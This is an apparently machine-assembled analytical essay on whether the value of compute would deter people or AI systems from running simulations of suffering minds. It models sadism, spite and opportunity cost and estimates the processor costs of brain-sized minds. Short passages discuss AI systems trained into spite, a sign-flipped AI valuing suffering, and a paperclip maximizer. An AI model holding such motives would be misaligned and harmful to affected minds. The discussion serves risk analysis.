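# Opportunity Cost of Compute as a Restraint on Gratuitous Suffering Simulations

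## Suffering simulations, compute and opportunity cost

A suffering simulation is a computation that contains a mind which really suffers. Nobody has knowingly made one, but people who think about the long-run future worry about them because a civilisation with enough computers could run such minds in vast numbers, and somebody might want to, for amusement, revenge or spite. The economic argument against this worry is that computing capacity ("compute", meaning processors, the time they run and the energy they use) is valuable. Anyone who uses it to torment a simulated victim gives up whatever else it could have done, and competitors who put theirs to better use should pull ahead. On this view, few future actors will accept that loss just to be cruel. Nobody seems to have written the argument down in full, though it appears in scattered remarks.

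### What a simulated mind would be

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad defines a simulation as any system that someone designs and creates to model another process. This includes weather forecasts and strategy games, which hardly anyone thinks contain minds. Saad focuses on simulations that model tens of thousands of minds or more. He estimates a chance of about 60% that such simulations could contain conscious minds, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do become feasible, he gives a 60% chance that people will run them on a large scale on purpose, and a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds. Both could happen, and Saad presents all three figures as guesses.

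One way to get a mind into a computer would be to copy a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve "emulation" for this and use "simulation" more narrowly than Saad does. In their terms, a simulation matches the original's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It would write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

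Human emulation is a long way off. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, and the cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method records every spike of every neuron across the whole brain of any animal. In September 2026 hobbyists connected a newly released fly wiring diagram to video games, and one Reddit user suggested that this amounted to torturing the fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. A month earlier, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) had shown in *The digital sphinx* that lifelike behaviour proves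 little. They attached a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to bridge the two, and this biologically meaningless combination produced highly realistic walking.

The other route is to train an AI system without using a brain as its template. Respondents to a survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

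### The assumption that digital minds can suffer

All discussion of suffering simulations rests on the disputed assumption that digital minds can suffer. Those who accept it usually rely on computational functionalism, the view that consciousness arises when the right kinds of computation occur, much as software runs on hardware. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes this view as the dominant framework of recent decades. Its main rival, biological naturalism, ties consciousness to the biology of living things. If biological naturalism is right, a perfect emulation of a person in agony might feel nothing.

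Opinion leans towards digital minds being possible, but the margin varies between the groups surveyed. Among the 67 experts Caviola and Saad surveyed, the median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, though they warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already found the idea plausible or important. Philosophers were more evenly split in a poll that *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites, with 39% accepting or leaning towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious and 27% rejecting or leaning against it.

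Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, tried to trace the sources of such disagreement. They built a model that combines a person's confidence in rival theories of consciousness with the evidence about a given system. Its estimates for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They caution that this range reflects the model's sensitivity to its assumptions and does not measure the real uncertainty. Much of the range came from the choice of theory, which can't be settled by further observation of the machines alone.

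A system would need more than consciousness to suffer. Chandaria and colleagues set out four necessary conditions from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The system must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own. It must be able to have states that feel bad. And it must be unable to see those states as mere representations, since seeing them that way could let it distance itself from them. Metzinger argues that a designer can rule out suffering by reliably leaving out any one of the four. Someone who wants a victim would have to include all four, and could not easily check the result because, as Chandaria and colleagues observe, a system optimised to talk and act like a human will show signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything.

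### S-risks

Much of the writing on this subject is about s-risks, short for suffering risks. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, follows David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in defining them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, so even factory farming doesn't qualify, and one tormented mind on one machine falls far short. Digital minds are part of the discussion because software can multiply in a way that animals can't.

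Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An agential s-risk arises when somebody wants to cause harm and does. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way to reach some other goal produces great suffering, and those responsible either don't care or won't accept a less efficient method to avoid it. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals suffering on many planets would be an example.

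The first of his agential motives is sadism, or pleasure in inflicting pain. He hopes that sadism will stay rare and that social pressure and law will restrain it, but notes that new technology could multiply the harm a single sadist does. The second is hatred, typically of another tribe, religion or party, which at its extreme becomes a wish to hurt the other side as much as possible. The third is retribution, the desire for vengeance for real or imagined wrongs. All three can reinforce one another in a war, where the parties may also threaten to bring about the worst outcomes they can to make an opponent yield. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks any given agent is unlikely to aim to create suffering, but points out that most of the mechanisms have precedents.

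### Gratuitous and instrumental suffering

Suffering is gratuitous when somebody wants it for itself, as amusement, revenge or a symbol, and instrumental when it comes along with a computation run for another purpose. Whether the suffering is itself the thing bought matters to the buyer's budget, and Baumann's distinction between agential and incidental s-risks doesn't quite match this one. He classes simulations run for entertainment as incidental, alongside factory farming, because the audience wants a spectacle, but some of the audience may want exactly the pain. Under his scheme, a threat that someone carries out is agential, although the person making it may care only about the ransom.

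We can tell them apart by asking whether the actor would lose anything if they got the same computation without the suffering, at no extra charge.

A player who keeps a game character in a burning room because it hurts wants the suffering itself, and would not be satisfied with a character that screamed but felt nothing. Today's characters feel next to nothing, if anything. In *Do video game characters matter morally*, published by Reducing Suffering, the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that they differ from animals only in degree, since many of them track their own health and act to preserve it, but he compares human sentience to a boulder and theirs to a grain of sand. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and the program adjusts it towards those that earn reward. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives such agents a very small but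 nonzero moral weight, partly because the brain's dopamine system appears to learn by a closely related rule. Even if he is right and the penalties really hurt some later, more elaborate agent, the laboratory training it would want only the trained agent and would gladly use a painless process that produced the same one.

Two wartime simulations offer a closer comparison, because they could look identical from outside. A general's planning system simulates a battle in full detail, including soldiers who feel their wounds, to learn which flank to attack. A victor simulates the same battle, with copies of the same enemies, to make them go through it again. The general stops when another run would no longer improve the plan, but the victor has no such stopping point, because the value of another run depends on the victor's hatred.

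The planning case comes from Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. Game-playing programs often choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, and he suggests that rival AI systems might do the same with hypothetical wars, in enough detail to contain sentient soldiers. He expects better methods to replace the current ones, but doubts that planning will ever work without some kind of simulation. Most of the suffering in his scenarios would not come from cruelty. To learn about extraterrestrials, a superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, including all the animals that die soon after birth. Scientists might explore the space of possible minds by running enormous numbers of learning agents that feel pain. "Suffering subroutines", his name for useful components that happen to resemble the pain programs in animal brains, might run throughout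 a large AI system because they work well. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would, he argues, do science and might experiment on sentient creatures along the way. He also mentions simulations for amusement, for the beauty of nature and as pets.

These scenarios are speculative, and each depends on the assumption about digital sentience. They do show that the economic reassurance, even if sound, would be limited, because expensive compute gives nobody a reason to stop a simulation that is worth what it costs to run. It may even favour suffering, if a painless version would need more computing than the painful one. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it unclear how feasible it is to design working digital minds that suffer little or not at all; large-scale suffering from digital labour is unlikely by default if this proves very easy, but otherwise some of those in charge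 may not bother.

### Sadism and spite

"Sadism" ordinarily means enjoying another's pain. Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines it more broadly, as an intrinsic preference for more suffering in at least some contexts. The sadist wants the suffering for itself, not for what it leads to, and need not take pleasure in it. A person who grimly believes that a murderer ought to suffer, and would be dissatisfied if the murderer did not, is a sadist in this sense. The definition therefore covers much of what Baumann lists under hatred and retribution. It excludes people who only look sadistic, such as a spectator who goes to bullfights for the matador's nerve and gives no thought to the bull.

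In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what other agents want. This motive may be directed at everyone, which they think is rare in humans, or only at wrongdoers or members of some group. They suggest that training could accidentally make AI systems spiteful, for instance if developers select whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, because hurting a competitor then helps an agent as much as doing better itself.

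Sadism and spite usually go together, since people who don't get what they want tend to suffer for it, but each can occur alone. Buhler gives the case of a sadist who hurts a willing partner and doesn't mind that the partner consents. The partner suffers, but nobody's wishes go unmet. An example of spite alone is an heir who cuts down an orchard because a dead rival had wanted it to stand. Nobody suffers, since the rival feels nothing and the heir is content. Buhler thinks such pure spite is rare, and that most spiteful people want to see the reaction.

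The distinction affects who would spend compute on a suffering simulation. A sadist needs a victim who can feel, which means meeting all of Metzinger's conditions, whereas the heir needs only an axe. A purely spiteful agent would have a use for simulated suffering mainly if someone else badly wanted there to be none.

### Opportunity cost and marginal cost

Suppose a homeowner keeps a model railway in a spare room that could be let for $600 a month. The opportunity cost of the railway is $600 a month, the value of the best alternative use the owner gives up. The marginal cost of an evening with the trains is the extra spending for that evening, a few cents of electricity. The mortgage is part of neither cost, because the owner pays it however the room is used.

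The two costs can differ widely. If no one will rent the space at any price, the railway's opportunity cost falls to zero, while the electricity costs the same as before. If a university opens nearby and rents double, the railway's opportunity cost doubles, even though the household bills stay the same.

A company that owns a data centre is in much the same position. It has already paid for the processors, so one more job costs little beyond electricity. If customers are waiting for the machines, that job also displaces a paying one, and the lost fee is its opportunity cost, but there is no such loss when half the machines are idle. An hour of simulated torment could therefore be expensive on a busy Monday afternoon and nearly free on a quiet Sunday night on the same hardware, whatever the market price of compute.

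A high opportunity cost also doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. The owner of the railway may know that the room would rent for exactly $600 a month and still prefer the trains to anything that money would buy.

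## The argument that gratuitous cruelty is too expensive

People who make the economic argument tend to do so in passing. Commenters on the forum Less Wrong, for instance, dismissed an imagined future AI that tortures those who failed to help create it on the ground that this would be a waste of resources, according to *Roko's Basilisk*. Put together from remarks of this kind, the argument runs as follows:

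1. Compute has valuable alternative uses.
2. Competition pushes actors towards those uses.
3. Gratuitous suffering returns nothing.
4. So competitive actors will not run it.

All of this sounds reasonable, but the conclusion only follows if we read the premises quite strictly.

### What the premises have to mean

The value of compute deters cruelty only if the actor, when choosing, has another use for it that they themselves value more than the cruelty. The owner of the model railway kept the trains despite having a valuable alternative.

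The argument works only if competition constrains everyone who has enough compute to do harm, and is strong enough to prevent small diversions of compute as well as large ones. A firm that sells a standard product at barely above cost may face such competition. Its shareholders do not, since they can spend their dividends on whatever they like, and neither does a government or company without serious rivals. Saad points out that a malevolent actor who had surpassed everyone else could torment simulated victims openly, because nobody could intervene.

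"Returns nothing" could mean that the suffering brings in no money, power or growth. This is close to true by definition, since the buyer of gratuitous suffering wants it for itself. It could also mean that the buyer gets nothing they value. In that case no one would have a reason to buy the suffering, whatever the competition or the price of compute, but sadists do value it. The argument can therefore use only the first meaning. In that sense gardens and opera tickets also return nothing, and people in very competitive economies spend a good deal on them.

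The claim that actors will not use compute for gratuitous cruelty could mean that they will use none or only a little. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) roughly estimated the computing power of a machine with the mass of a large planet and calculated that it could simulate the entire mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. The machine's owners could devote all but a millionth of that power to productive work and still simulate human history about once a second. Using only a little compute for cruelty could therefore still cause a great deal of suffering, and the claim that none will be used has to hold for every actor, including the strangest and richest.

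### The spending condition

A little algebra shows what price can and can't do. Suppose an actor can buy cruelty by the hour. Let v be the value to that actor of the first hour, p its price in dollars, and λ (lambda) the value to the same actor of a dollar spent on the best alternative. Buying the hour gains v and gives up λ × p, so it is worthwhile only if v > λp. Dividing both sides by p gives the spending condition:

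v/p > λ

An actor buys a first hour of cruelty only if it yields more value per dollar than anything else the actor could buy. This condition can also be written as v/λ > p, where v/λ is the most the actor would pay for that hour.

For someone who rents compute, p is what they pay for it. For an owner, p is the fee they give up if the machine could otherwise be rented out, or the cost of electricity if it would otherwise sit idle. Where the law forbids torment, p also includes the expected penalty.

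Suppose a retired shipowner hates his former business partner and could make a simulated copy of the partner suffer for $50 an hour. (All figures here are invented.) He spends $1 million a year on other things, and the last of those dollars brings him one unit of satisfaction, so λ is 1. The first hour of torment would bring him 20 units, or 0.4 per dollar, which is less than he gets by spending the money elsewhere. He would pay at most $20 for the hour, so he doesn't buy it at $50.

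A change in any one of the three quantities can reverse his decision:

| Situation | v | p | v/p | λ | Does he buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | $50 | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| The price falls | 20 | $10 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| He becomes four times as rich | 20 | $50 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| His hatred deepens | 80 | $50 | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |

The condition covers only the first hour. How many more hours he buys depends on how soon he tires of it. If the price is $10 and a second hour would bring him just 5 units, he stops after the first.

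### When the price falls

The price of simulating a victim may well fall. Saad notes that training advanced digital agents is expensive but that running them on many tasks at once is then relatively cheap. A sadist might not have to pay for the training if someone else had already done it for an ordinary commercial purpose. The expected penalty could also shrink. Malevolent people already have an incentive to hide what they do, and Saad expects simulations to make hiding easier, because a large one might fit into a small space or run on a computer that outsiders can't inspect.

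*Digital Minds Must Be Protected from Torture* describes a future in which extreme sadistic crimes are as easy to commit as sharing illegal images online is now. As evidence of demand, it notes that some people already talk online about enjoying putting characters generated by language models through gory or distressing scenes. These people enjoy depictions of suffering that cost almost nothing to produce, but they may not want real suffering. The essay also considers the objection that anyone who wants to torture animals in secret can already do so quite easily, and replies that digital minds could be made to suffer far more intensely than any animal. That is a good reason to worry about the harm each sadist could do, but the objection is still relevant to restraint, because where cruelty to animals is cheap and most people abstain anyway, the price can't be what stops them.

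Cheaper computing in general also matters less than it appears to in the table. If everything else the shipowner wants also runs on computers, then when compute becomes five times cheaper, an hour of torment drops from $50 to $10, but each dollar also buys five times as much of everything else. As long as he still has plenty of uses for compute, λ rises from 1 to 5, and the 2 units per dollar he would get from torment compare no better with his other options than before. Cheaper hardware makes torment more attractive to him only if some of his other wants don't depend on computing, or if he starts to run out of things worth computing. If somebody finds a more efficient way to simulate his partner in particular, torment gets cheaper without the offsetting rise in λ.

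### When other spending loses its value

The very rich could run out of other things to buy. In an essay written with Fin Moorhouse for *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that society's decision-makers after the arrival of advanced AI may be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most wants weaken as they are satisfied, so we should expect people with enormous wealth to direct most of their deliberate spending to the wants that weaken most slowly.

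Their model is a utility function of the form U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is self-interested consumption and y is altruistic spending. Each additional dollar of x adds less utility than the one before, while every dollar of y adds the same amount. All spending therefore goes to x at first, then switches to y once another dollar of x would add less utility than a dollar of y.

The mathematics is the same if y stands for cruelty. Suppose the value of the shipowner's other spending grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that λ halves each time that spending doubles. If he has $4 million a year to spend and buys no cruelty, λ is 0.25, so the first hour of torment, at 0.4 units per dollar, is worth buying. He then moves money into torment until λ rises to 0.4, which happens when he spends $2.5 million on everything else. If each hour is worth as much to him as the first, the remaining $1.5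 million buys 30,000 hours a year, on several machines at once, and he spends all further income on torment too.

Much depends on that "if". A grudge that one afternoon would satisfy never takes up much of anyone's budget, however rich they are. But MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that the desires that outlast the others needn't be kind. They imagine people who want ever more shrines to their own image or who collect galaxies. An inexhaustible hatred would fit the model just as well.

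They also offer some evidence that wealth changes spending less than the model predicts. They estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that billionaires give away about $50 billion of that, or 6%. They take this as weak evidence that even vast wealth won't much increase the share spent on altruism. It is equally weak evidence that vast wealth won't lead people with a mild taste for cruelty to spend heavily on it.

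### When the motive is strong

In the last row of the table, the shipowner's circumstances are the same as at the start, but he hates his partner four times as much. The economic argument sets no upper limit on v. If someone would give up everything for revenge, no price smaller than their whole fortune will deter them.

People with a strong motive to simulate suffering also have a reason to reduce the compute it requires. In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a story by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a djinn wants to make a human being suffer in simulation and keeps finding ways to do less computing. It realises it could calculate the victim's state only every few seconds or minutes, then begins to worry about whether computing a tenth of the steps would produce a tenth of the suffering, and whether a single step in which the victim remembers suffering would count. The djinn never treats the amount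 of computing as a reason to leave the human alone. It might cut so much that no one is left to suffer, but only by accident, and the same search could just as well find an efficient way to make someone suffer.

### Bostrom's remark about inefficient pleasure

Bostrom's paper contains something close to the economic argument, although he wasn't writing about cruelty. He was considering why almost no technologically mature civilisation might choose to run "ancestor-simulations", detailed re-creations of its forebears' lives. He suggests that these simulations might have negligible scientific value for minds so advanced. Those minds might also regard recreation as "merely a very inefficient way of getting pleasure", since stimulating the brain's reward centres directly would give them the same pleasure using far fewer resources.

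In the spending condition, this amounts to claiming that λ will be high, because a dollar spent on brain stimulation will bring more pleasure than a dollar spent on any other kind of fun. The same reasoning covers someone who torments simulated people for the thrill, because a device that delivered only the thrill would be cheaper. But it doesn't cover anyone who, like the shipowner, wants the suffering itself. To him, an electrode that gave him a warm sense of revenge while the partner's copy lived happily would be a fraud.

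Bostrom offers the idea with a "maybe" and acknowledges that much would have to be true for almost nobody to run ancestor-simulations. Many people alive today would run them if they had the resources, so their descendants would have to lose the desire, or laws would have to stop them. Widespread moral disapproval wouldn't be enough without a social structure able to enforce a ban. He concludes that societies without ancestor-simulations would contain no relatively wealthy, independent agents who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them. A society without gratuitous suffering simulations could differ less from ours, since it would only have to lack people with one particular desire or keep them from acting on it. Even so, opportunity cost alone is unlikely to rule out these simulations where some people are both rich and free.

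### Actors with no motive

An actor who is indifferent to suffering has v = 0, so the spending condition becomes 0 > λ, which is false at any price as long as money has some other use. Such an actor wouldn't buy cruelty even at a cent an hour. Cost is only a tie-breaker for this actor. If the compute were free and had no other use, they would have no reason to run the torment and no reason not to, and the smallest cost would decide against it.

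Much of the reassurance people draw from the economic argument seems to come from the stock example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would be odd for this AI to torture anyone for fun, because it has no wish to. Torture would also use up resources it could turn into paperclips, but the AI would still have no wish to torture anyone if its resources were unlimited, whereas a sadist who had held back only to save resources would start at once.

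An actor who cares about the victim has a negative v and would refuse even if the simulation were free. So cost changes behaviour only when v is above zero but no greater than λp, meaning that the actor wants to be cruel but not enough to justify the cost. In the shipowner's original situation, this means he values the first hour at between 0 and 50 units. If he valued it at more than 50, he would run the simulation despite the cost.

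In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) defines a "hyperexistential risk" as the risk of an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He recommends keeping the design of any advanced AI far from every design that could have such effects. His example begins with a system that contains an exact representation of what humans value.

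A benevolent design might be closer to the danger than an indifferent one, because an error that reverses the sign of an AI's goals would leave a v of zero at zero but turn a strongly negative v into a strongly positive one. Saad mentions a real case in which a flipped sign in the training process led OpenAI to inadvertently train its early language model GPT-2 to express negative sentiment while the developers were asleep. An advanced AI with that fault would place a high value on producing suffering, so the price of compute would do little to restrain it.

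### How rare cruel motives are

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gives a reason for optimism that is separate from the argument from cost but easily confused with it. He argues that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but that "people rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". He suggests that even the worst atrocities were typically a means to some other end or a side effect of pursuing one, and that sadistic acts may have been partly motivated by a desire to hold on to power and signal status.

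This is a claim about v and has no bearing on p or λ. If MacAskill is right, most people would not be cruel to simulated victims even if compute were free. If he is wrong and many people are sadists, compute might still be too expensive for most of them. The two claims complement each other, since fewer people need to be deterred by expense if few are tempted, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

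Even if few people do evil for its own sake, v could still be above zero for many others. Some people who want a wrongdoer to suffer for the sake of justice might pay for a suffering simulation, and they would be no exception to MacAskill's asymmetry. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Ingmar Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept the asymmetry but still see a considerable risk of excessive revenge, because people can work themselves into a rage that has no counterpart in gratitude.

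Their main objection concerns harm that nobody wants for its own sake. It is much easier to damage a working system than to keep it working. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day and kill or injure many people, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many single-handedly. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they are liable to do great harm to others for a smaller benefit to their own side. They can also do great harm by mistake. A hellish future could therefore come about even if nobody aimed for it.

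### Suffering that earns its keep

The economic argument doesn't apply to the kind of suffering Persson and Savulescu have in mind, because its premise that suffering brings no return is false in that case. Suppose a company can spend $50 to run a computation that contains a suffering mind and produces a result worth $70. The company is indifferent to the suffering, so v is zero, but it runs the computation because it makes $20.

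Now suppose a painless version would produce the same result for $65. An indifferent company has no reason to spend the extra $15. A company that cares will spend it only if preventing the suffering is worth more to it than 15λ, the value of spending that $15 elsewhere. So the high λ that held the shipowner back also makes a company less likely to pay to prevent suffering. And if rivals use the painful method and push the price of the result down to $55, the company using the painless one loses $10 on every sale.

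Saad describes a scenario like this, one of several that he doesn't consider especially likely. Emulated human brains arrive in 2090 and can do any mental work more cheaply than people can. Some jurisdictions ban their labour, out of ethical concern or to protect human jobs, and investment moves to places that allow it. Opposition dwindles, and emulations come to dominate the workforce nearly everywhere. The scenario doesn't require these workers to suffer, but Saad warns elsewhere that digital workers might be most productive when anxious and extremely focused.

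Saad lists six kinds of catastrophic simulation, and only the kind he attributes to malevolent actors is defined by an aim to cause harm. The others are research, entertainment, digital labour, manipulation and the internal workings of superintelligent systems. Some of these, most obviously entertainment, could attract sadists, but each also has users who are indifferent to the suffering. Researchers, for example, would have to simulate a great many histories to get a usable estimate of how often wars break out. Barring a catastrophe or strict regulation that halts technological progress, Saad thinks it is more than 90% likely that people will run at least thousands of large social simulations for research, entertainment or economic purposes within a century. He expects most such simulations to contain no conscious minds.

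## What it would cost to run a suffering mind

If compute is too valuable to waste on cruelty, a suffering mind should be expensive to run. Nobody knows how much compute one would need. The closest estimate is for matching what a human brain can do, which would cost between a few hundred dollars and a few million dollars a year at late-2026 prices.

### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a person does. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough. He considered values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

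The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second comes from adding up the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. If each synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, multiplying these figures gives that range. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already roughly imitate, such as the retina, but he trusted this method less.

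The figure of 10²¹ is based more on physics. Landauer's principle sets a tiny minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

He calls all these numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Later estimates don't seem to have narrowed the range much.

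### Rent and electricity

A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI work and draws about 0.7 kilowatts.

A recent computing job gives an idea of what processors cost to rent. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, used about 4,900 processor-days to split a very large number into its prime factors. Lu valued that computing time at about $414,000, or roughly $3.50 per processor-hour, according to kjfriedo's Slovak news item *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. If an H100-class processor rents for that much, a year of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $31,000. At the often assumed rate of $2 an hour, it would cost $17,520.

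The electricity is far cheaper. Drawing 0.7 kilowatts for a year uses 6,132 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $490 at an assumed industrial rate of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Computing the mind needs | Processors | Rent per hour | Rent per year | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | one-hundredth of one | 3.5 cents | $310 | $5 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | $3.50 | $31,000 | $490 |
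| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | $350 | $3.1 million | $49,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1 million | $3.5 million | $31 billion | $490 million |

At the middle estimate, renting the computing power for a year of torment would cost about as much as a modest new car. The shipowner who would pay at most $20 for the first hour of his partner's suffering would pay $3.50 but not $350. The price would deter him only if simulating his partner took more than about six processors. The plausible range runs from a hundredth of a processor to a hundred processors, so we can't tell from these estimates whether he would be deterred.

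### What the estimate leaves out

Carlsmith counted only operations and assumed that the computer would have enough memory and could move data fast enough. He says the number of operations is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. Storing the strengths of all the connections in Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

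An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 125,000 of them to hold 10,000 terabytes. Renting that many would cost nearly $440,000 an hour, which would deter almost anyone. A better-designed program might need far less memory, and several victims might share some of it. Copies of one simulated person, for example, could share whatever doesn't differ between them, just as millions of people can talk to a chatbot that uses the same stored model. Even if the first victim were ruinously expensive to simulate, each additional copy might then be fairly cheap.

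The table also leaves out the computation needed to create the software, which could be enormous for anyone who couldn't copy somebody else's. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

The largest gap is that Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to perform tasks, and a mind could suffer without performing them well. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If mice can suffer and the cost scales with the number of neurons, renting enough computing for a mouse-sized mind would cost around $30 a year by the middle estimate. But suffering might depend on biological details that a program could leave out while still doing everything a person does. Simulating those details could cost far more than anything in the table, and if consciousness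 requires living tissue, no amount of computing would produce a mind that suffers.

### Idle, off-peak and obsolete machines

The rent in the table is more than 60 times the electricity bill, but an owner whose processor would otherwise sit idle pays only for the electricity.

Processors sit idle for several reasons. Demand for a service falls when most of its users are asleep, so a company with enough processors for the afternoon has some to spare at night. A large job may need 64 processors close together and leave scattered groups of three or four that are no use for the next large job. Companies that offer many AI models also keep processors on standby for models that are rarely used. In 2025 Alibaba reported that Aegaeon, a system that lets many models share processors, had cut the number needed for one group of models from 1,192 to 213.

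Obsolete hardware is also cheap to use because few customers will pay much for such slow chips, so their owner might give up little else by running them. Nvidia's older V100 does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so it takes ten of them to match an H100. Their electricity would cost about $2,100 a year, more than four times as much as the H100's but still far less than renting an H100.

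But anyone with idle machines can rent them out or find other work for them. The processors that Aegaeon frees, for example, can do something else. *ROSE* (2026) describes a way to use processors that serve customers for some of the trial runs in training AI agents. As such methods improve, an hour of idle processor time becomes worth more, so its owner gives up more by using it for torment.

This raises the cost of cruelty, but not all the way to the normal rent. Customers pay less for time that may end without warning, and some owners won't let strangers' programs run next to confidential data. Scattered minutes may also not be worth the trouble of selling. A simulation that its owner can pause and resume at will would be well suited to this leftover time.

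### Spare compute during a shortage

Compute was scarce in 2026, so one might expect little to be left over for gratuitous suffering simulations. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work* that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each in November and that demand still exceeded supply. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

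Supply was also growing. Broadcom's shipments of one type of AI chip doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a brain-sized mind, and memory is no obstacle, the third-quarter shipments could run 2 million such minds at once, although buyers wanted the chips for other purposes.

Yet in September 2026, in the middle of this shortage, two engineers found enough spare capacity to break a mathematical record twice. RSA is a widely used encryption system that is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. The RSA Factoring Challenge, a contest that has since ended, published a series of such numbers for people to factor. The record had stood since 2020 until Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, found 16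 days later with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. This was still the public record on 1 December, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attacks.

Lu said that the RSA-260 job ran on spare or fragmented capacity that had no other use, and therefore had no marginal cost. The marginal cost was not quite zero, because a modern processor draws more power when it is working than when it is idle. On the assumptions used above, the electricity for 4,900 processor-days would cost at most about $6,600, or 1.6% of the $414,000 that the same time would have cost on the market.

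The later job, factoring RSA-896, was bigger. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used idle GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the job at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. Renting them at $3.50 an hour each would have cost about $920,000. If each was as fast as an H100, they could instead have run about 1,100 minds for ten days at Carlsmith's middle estimate, again leaving memory aside.

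Even that is less than one ten-thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. A diversion this small would hardly affect a large AI company's ability to compete, so competition alone gives managers little reason to look for one.

Factoring a contest number has some value, however. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes the worldwide excitement when Lu posted one of the factors of RSA-260 online. Cognition sells the AI agents that helped with the work, and Anthropic sells Claude, so both companies stood to gain from the publicity. A simulation of someone in agony would bring them no benefit and could do them great harm if it came out. Lu and Weis could also tell everyone what they had done, whereas a sadist on the staff would have to hide the job from colleagues. Since the computing would be nearly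 free, a simulated victim in that situation would have to rely on supervision and the fear of disgrace for protection.

### How fast the price is falling

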